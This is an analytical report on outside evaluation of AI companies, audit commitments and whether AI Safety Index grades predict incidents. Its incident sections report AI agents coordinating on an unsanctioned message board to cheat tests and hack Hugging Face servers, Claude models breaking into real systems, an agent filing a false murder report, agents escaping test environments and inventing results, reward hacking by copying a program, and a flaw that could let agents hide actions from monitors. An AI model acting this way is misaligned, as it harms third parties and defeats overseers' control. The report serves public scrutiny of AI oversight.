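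The table gives terms reported by NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Alignment here means whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, except customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can dispute in public |
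| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Material for reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports, with confidential evidence redacted |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Selected models, and OpenAI's alignment tests and their results | Nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
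| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models, including during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Evaluators' funding also varies. Anthropic's first named evaluator was Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic pays Accenture, but has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. By that standard, Accenture is a poor choice, however good its staff are.

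On 5 November, METR published a study of Anthropic for which its researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR described its access as "unprecedented", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

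Readers got much less evidence than METR did. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most useful, so the public has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also said the study had begun well before the September promise and was separate from it.

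McCandlish's reason is plausible, since a recipe for faster AI development could do harm. But the redactions hid evidence on a question of great public interest. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Outsiders can't tell from the public version whether she was right. The study still has an advantage over a company report, because METR had less reason than Anthropic to prefer a particular answer.

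On 16 November, OpenAI announced Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than METR's proposal for such assessments.

The assessors will have much less access than an employee does. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months but may speak only to staff OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied in the same story that embedded evaluations have no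 agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the outage. If it has no logs and OpenAI won't confirm the outage, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company keep some true statements out of the report.

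Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors as well. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the article's criticism. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. Zvi agreed with them but welcomed the projects as a first step. He pointed out that none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is what people grading the labs most need to know.

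Investigators need enough time as well as more access. When METR and another non-profit investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, the researchers had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the output of these agents was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

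### The White House accord and audit laws

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, extends outside checks to more companies. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to set up internal controls and a team to check them, to use an independent external auditor or evaluator, and to have a board committee oversee the work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, Mistral and the three Chinese developers are not part of the accord.

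Each company hires its own auditor, who assesses whether its controls and monitoring work as intended. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four commitments requires the company to publish the findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore both announce a successful audit after very different examinations.

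The signatories met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the end of January, 120 days after its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

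OpenAI counts its four assessors towards its commitments under the accord. It may well be right to, because those commitments fall well short of what Altman promised. "Has an independent auditor" would therefore be a weak indicator for a future scorecard. Raters would need to find out what the auditor could see and whether it could publish an unfavourable result.

State law could make audits harder to avoid. Illinois' SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, so no company has yet had to complete one under it. In financial auditing, the company under audit normally pays, and licensing rules and legal liability discourage the auditor from being too lenient. AI auditing has few such safeguards yet. California's register of auditors could help by showing who is qualified, but registration doesn't give an auditor access to a company's records or the right to publish findings.

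A court can compel evidence that a voluntary programme leaves out. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the week the company announced its assessors, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The state can seek internal documents, as well as sworn testimony from witnesses OpenAI didn't choose. Litigation is slow, though, and a settlement could keep most of that evidence out of public view.

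## Whether grades predict or change what companies do

OpenAI, which California is suing over the Hugging Face attack, has the second-highest score in the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for that score on 3 June 2026, more than a month before the attack. The reviewers couldn't have known about the incidents that companies reported over the following months, so those incidents can be used to check the grades.

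### The incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. Around 1,200 agents worked together to cheat on the tests, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated the hack on an unsanctioned message board.

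OpenAI had warnings before the attack. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that OpenAI's models had reached the open internet by 26 May and that an internal team noticed. That was eight days before the Institute's cut-off, but only OpenAI knew. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and that the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test.

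On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems after a mistake in an outside firm's test environment gave them internet access. UK AISI reported another on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. According to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts internet access for internal AI agent tests*, Anthropic later found that its agents had also exploited websites, including some run by US government agencies, and that one agent had sent Philadelphia police a false murder report.

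Meta said its models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. The evidence on Google DeepMind is less specific. In May, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for instance by escaping a test environment or inventing results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied internal models and unpublished information for the report.

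These four companies have the four highest grades in the Index. Counting incidents doesn't show that better-graded companies fail more often, because the number the public hears about also depends on how many tasks a company's agents carry out, how often the company notices misbehaviour and how often it discloses it.

Suppose one company's agents carry out a million tasks and escape their test environment once in every 100,000, or ten times in total. The company notices eight of these escapes and publishes them all. A second company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks and escape once in every 10,000, which also makes ten escapes, but the company notices two and publishes one. The first company appears to have eight times as many failures, although its agents are a tenth as likely to escape per task.

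The real companies differ in all these ways. The leaders run more agents, and more powerful ones, and they deliberately test how much damage those agents can do. Searching harder turns up more incidents. Anthropic found the false murder report in a review it began in July. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity as a result of its review since the attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Lower-graded companies have incidents too. The Index records one in which an Alibaba Cloud agent acted without permission, and reviewers thought the company had handled it properly.

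However, more testing and disclosure don't excuse every failure. OpenAI failed when it continued the test after the June alert, regardless of how many agents it was running.

The reviewers' written comments were a better guide to this failure than the grade in Risk Assessment, the domain that sounds most relevant. OpenAI had the highest score there, but the Future of Life Institute also recommended that it assess the risks of internal use before using models broadly inside the company, rather than after. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Another domain, Existential Safety, covers the monitoring of models inside the company, and OpenAI and Anthropic both got a D+ in it. Those low grades fit what happened, although the companies' ranking doesn't.

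Gray Swan's tests allow a fairer comparison because every model faces the same scenarios. Whitehead reports that the seven models that cheated least were all from OpenAI and Anthropic, while xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and a model from Z.ai was among the worst. These results agree with the grades except for Google DeepMind, which ranks third in the Index but whose Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated even more often than Grok. They support the grades only partly, because the tests cover one kind of misbehaviour and some of the models are newer than those the reviewers considered.

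### What a fair test would need

To find out whether grades predict failures, researchers would need from each company:

- the number of tasks its agents carried out, with and without safeguards
- every incident above a common level of severity, under one definition
- the date of each incident, so that only those after the grading cut-off count
- access to its logs, so that the same outsiders can search every company's equally hard

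METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. Investigators would still need AI to help read the logs, and METR's team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the hack. The team noticed no cases of the model lying, but Mother Jones quotes them admitting that they might have missed some.

Chance would also make the results hard to interpret. Suppose one company averages two serious incidents every six months and another averages four. If incidents occur independently, the safer company will record at least as many as the other in about 27% of six-month periods. With only nine companies, the rank correlation between grades and failures would have to reach about 0.7 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Researchers would probably need several years of data, and both the companies and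 the Index would change during that time.

### Weakened promises to pause

A grade for a written commitment is useful only while the commitment lasts. The reviewers found that the four top-ranked companies had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models approached dangerous limits. The table compares these changes with the companies' grades for Safety Frameworks.

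| Company | What reviewers said about the promise | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replaced a commitment to a unilateral pause with "consideration" of one, depending on competitors | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | "Leaves room for adjustments on requirements contingent upon competitor behaviors" | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | In effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions | C+ | C |
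| Meta | Backslid on its pause commitments | D+ | C- |

Two of the four companies got a better grade and only one got a worse one. The reviewers gave no dates for the changes, so some may already have counted against a company in December. But the grade also covers everything else in a framework. Reviewers praised Anthropic's framework for its definitions, thresholds and risk tiers, and Meta's for describing how its models could cause harm. None of the domain's four indicators specifically measures whether a company has kept its earlier promises, so a longer and more detailed document can earn a higher grade even after the company has removed its most demanding promise.

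One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". That reviewer may well have given Anthropic a low grade that was outweighed by more lenient reviewers' grades. The Institute could make such retreats harder to miss by printing the old and new wording of each commitment side by side and marking it as stronger, unchanged or weaker.

Companies have a reasonable argument for pausing only if their rivals do too. If the most careful developer stops alone, less careful rivals may take the lead, and the world could end up less safe. But every developer can use the same argument. If three companies each promise to stop only after the other two have stopped, none will stop, even if all three would prefer to stop together.

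A common trigger and a way to verify compliance could solve this problem, but the companies have not agreed on either. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause. Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support one. The Future of Life Institute points out that none of them promised to pause first. The companies' proposals also leave out what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

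### The pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their work anyway, without waiting for each other or for the Chinese developers. No grade reflects these pauses, because the Institute hasn't published a new edition since July.

| Company and date | Cause | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | The Hugging Face attack | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
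| Anthropic, announced 31 August | The July incidents | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and outside cybersecurity tests, both on unreleased models | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI, September | A research model got limited internet access | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |

*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had earlier argued it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its own safeguards. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and required each reassigned team to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. A reader of the company's weakened pledge would not have predicted these costly steps.

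The pauses are still a poor substitute for the old promises to pause at a danger threshold. Those promises were meant to prevent harm, but these pauses all came after a model had done something it shouldn't have. They were also short and partial, and each company decided for itself what to stop and when to restart. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the pauses were a good first step, but he asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

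Outsiders couldn't verify some of OpenAI's claims about the security of its systems. Before resuming training on 1 October, the company had AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and it fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that agents had no trivial route to the internet that would also hide their activity from its monitors. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI risks, reported that their review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its main safeguards, but the two groups hadn't checked the fixes.

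Raters could measure how long a company takes to act on a warning rather than simply reward pauses, because a company whose agents never escape has less reason to pause. At OpenAI, 54 days passed between 26 May, when the models had reached the internet, and 19 July, when the company detected the suspicious activity that led it to the breach. It has since introduced tools meant to alert its safety staff within 30 minutes and to stop the work automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. For a future edition of the Index, raters could ask for records showing how often the tools did this.

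Nothing suggests that a scorecard caused the pauses. Nolan reports that some in the industry credited an open letter. In it, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help create a way to slow development. But the incidents that prompted the letter may also have led to the pauses directly. Both companies were also reportedly preparing to sell shares, which gave them another reason to reassure the public.

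### Changes that followed criticism

The Institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He said more than half of the companies had taken part, when at first there was little or no interest. The claim is plausible, but Tegmark is judging his own organisation's influence, and companies can discuss the survey internally without changing what they do. Participation also hasn't grown since December, when five of eight companies answered. In the latest survey, five of nine did.

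Scores haven't generally improved either. Of the eight companies graded in both December and July, only Meta scored higher the second time, and scores fell by 0.16 points on average. Stricter reviewers or rising standards may explain some of the fall, and the companies might have done even worse without the Index. But if grades strongly influenced companies, more of them would probably have improved.

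OpenAI is more likely to have published its whistleblowing policy because of press coverage than because of scorecards. The Institute's own July 2025 edition said that OpenAI published the policy only after press reports exposed the company's non-disparagement terms, which stopped former staff from criticising it.

Anthropic's policy is a better candidate, because the company published it after telling the Institute in a survey that it expected to share more soon. The survey may have prompted or hastened publication. But California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January, requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers, so Anthropic had to review its arrangements around that time anyway. No public evidence distinguishes the survey's effect from the law's.

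Meta would have risen from sixth place in December to fourth in July even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai both fell below that. Its 0.22-point gain is better evidence of a real change. Reviewers attributed the gain partly to a fuller safety framework, and they also noticed a change in Meta's attitude after a leadership reshuffle. But the Institute itself observed that companies were publishing and updating their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

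The strongest evidence that scorecards change what companies do comes from Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. Companies disclosed new information during the scoring, when researchers asked for it, which makes the link easy to see. But disclosing information is much easier than changing how models are trained or tested, so this success may not extend to safety itself.

A better test would compare companies that a scorecard grades with similar ones it doesn't. It would also check whether graded companies improve more on what the reviewers criticised than on other points. Mistral, which the Institute first graded in July, would be a useful case. The reviewers told it to publish a safety framework and take existential safety seriously. If it does both within a year and ungraded European developers don't, it will be fair to give the Index some of the credit.

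Government pressure will make it harder to judge whether grades change what companies do. The Institute told Google DeepMind and Meta to set up audits, but both have since agreed to outside audits under the White House accord. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would go further and let the government block dangerous models. If the next Index raises either company's grade for hiring an auditor, government pressure will be a more likely reason for the hire than the Index.

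### When a grade becomes a target

Critics of ratings often cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure loses its value once people treat it as a target. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack gives an example. During training, one agent was supposed to recreate a program, but it broke in, copied the original and received the reward for success. The reward was a good measure of skill only as long as agents didn't look for another way to get it.

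The same thing can happen to safety grades only if companies want a better grade, have an easier way to get one than becoming safer, and can use it without being penalized.

American law schools want to rank higher in the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings. The sociologists Michael Sauder and Ryon Lancaster found in 2006 that a school's rank affected how many people applied and how strong the applicants were. AI companies have much less at stake in their grades. Four of the nine didn't answer the Institute's survey, and there is no good evidence that customers choose a model by its developer's grade. The incentive to earn better grades could grow if investors or government buyers started using them.

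Law schools also found easy ways to rise in the rankings. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), Sauder and Wendy Espeland described how some schools put students with low test scores into part-time programmes, which the ranking left out. This raised the full-time students' average score, although the school was teaching the same people. In 2011 the University of Illinois found that its law school had gone further and reported false test scores and grades for several years.

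The AI Safety Index has at least seven indicators that a company can satisfy largely on paper. Five are in Information Sharing:

- answering the Institute's survey
- endorsing the statement on superintelligence
- signing the Seoul commitments
- signing the EU's code of practice
- reporting to the G7's Hiroshima process

The other two are in Governance and Accountability and cover whether a company publishes a whistleblowing policy and how good that policy is. If reviewers weighted the indicators in each domain equally, the seven would make up 5/60 + 2/24, or one sixth, of the overall score. A company that went from no credit to full credit on all seven would gain at most 0.72 points. That is more than the gap between Mistral in last place and Alibaba Cloud in sixth, and the company could gain it without changing its models or tests.

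These steps have some value because the G7 reports contain real information and the EU code brings obligations. The Safety Frameworks domain, another sixth of the score, also depends on what companies write. Doing well there takes more work, but a company can still write a good framework and not follow it.

Some companies' written policies already differ from their practice. Reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but noted that the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They made similar complaints about the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud. This is evidence that companies could game the grades, but it does not show that any of them wrote a policy to get a better grade.

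Raters can respond when they notice a loophole. *U.S. News* eventually closed one by counting part-time students. The Institute's reviewers have more freedom than a formula allows, because they can ignore an indicator they consider empty. One reviewer dismissed some companies' safety commitments as "generic and used only as a reference", and the panel lowered Meta's governance grade because of how the company treated dissent.

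Indicators based on conduct, such as the whistleblowing track record, major safety incidents and independent review of a company's tests, are harder to satisfy with written policies alone. Even these can backfire, because a company that loses points for each known incident may stop looking for incidents or define them narrowly.

The raters' best reply to the objection about paper commitments is that a written promise lets outsiders criticize a company if it later backs away. The Index's reviewers could accuse Anthropic of retreating only because it had earlier made a stronger promise in writing. Mistral, which has never published a safety framework, escaped that criticism. The panel therefore wants companies to treat their stated limits as binding and others to keep reminding them of what they promised.

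That works best when the promise has legal force. Under California's law, a large developer can face a fine for failing to follow its own published framework. But a company can avoid the penalty by rewriting the framework before breaking it, and the law gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague. Numerical promises are the easiest to enforce. If OpenAI takes three days to respond to its next serious alert, anyone who learns of the delay can compare it with the 30 minutes OpenAI promised.
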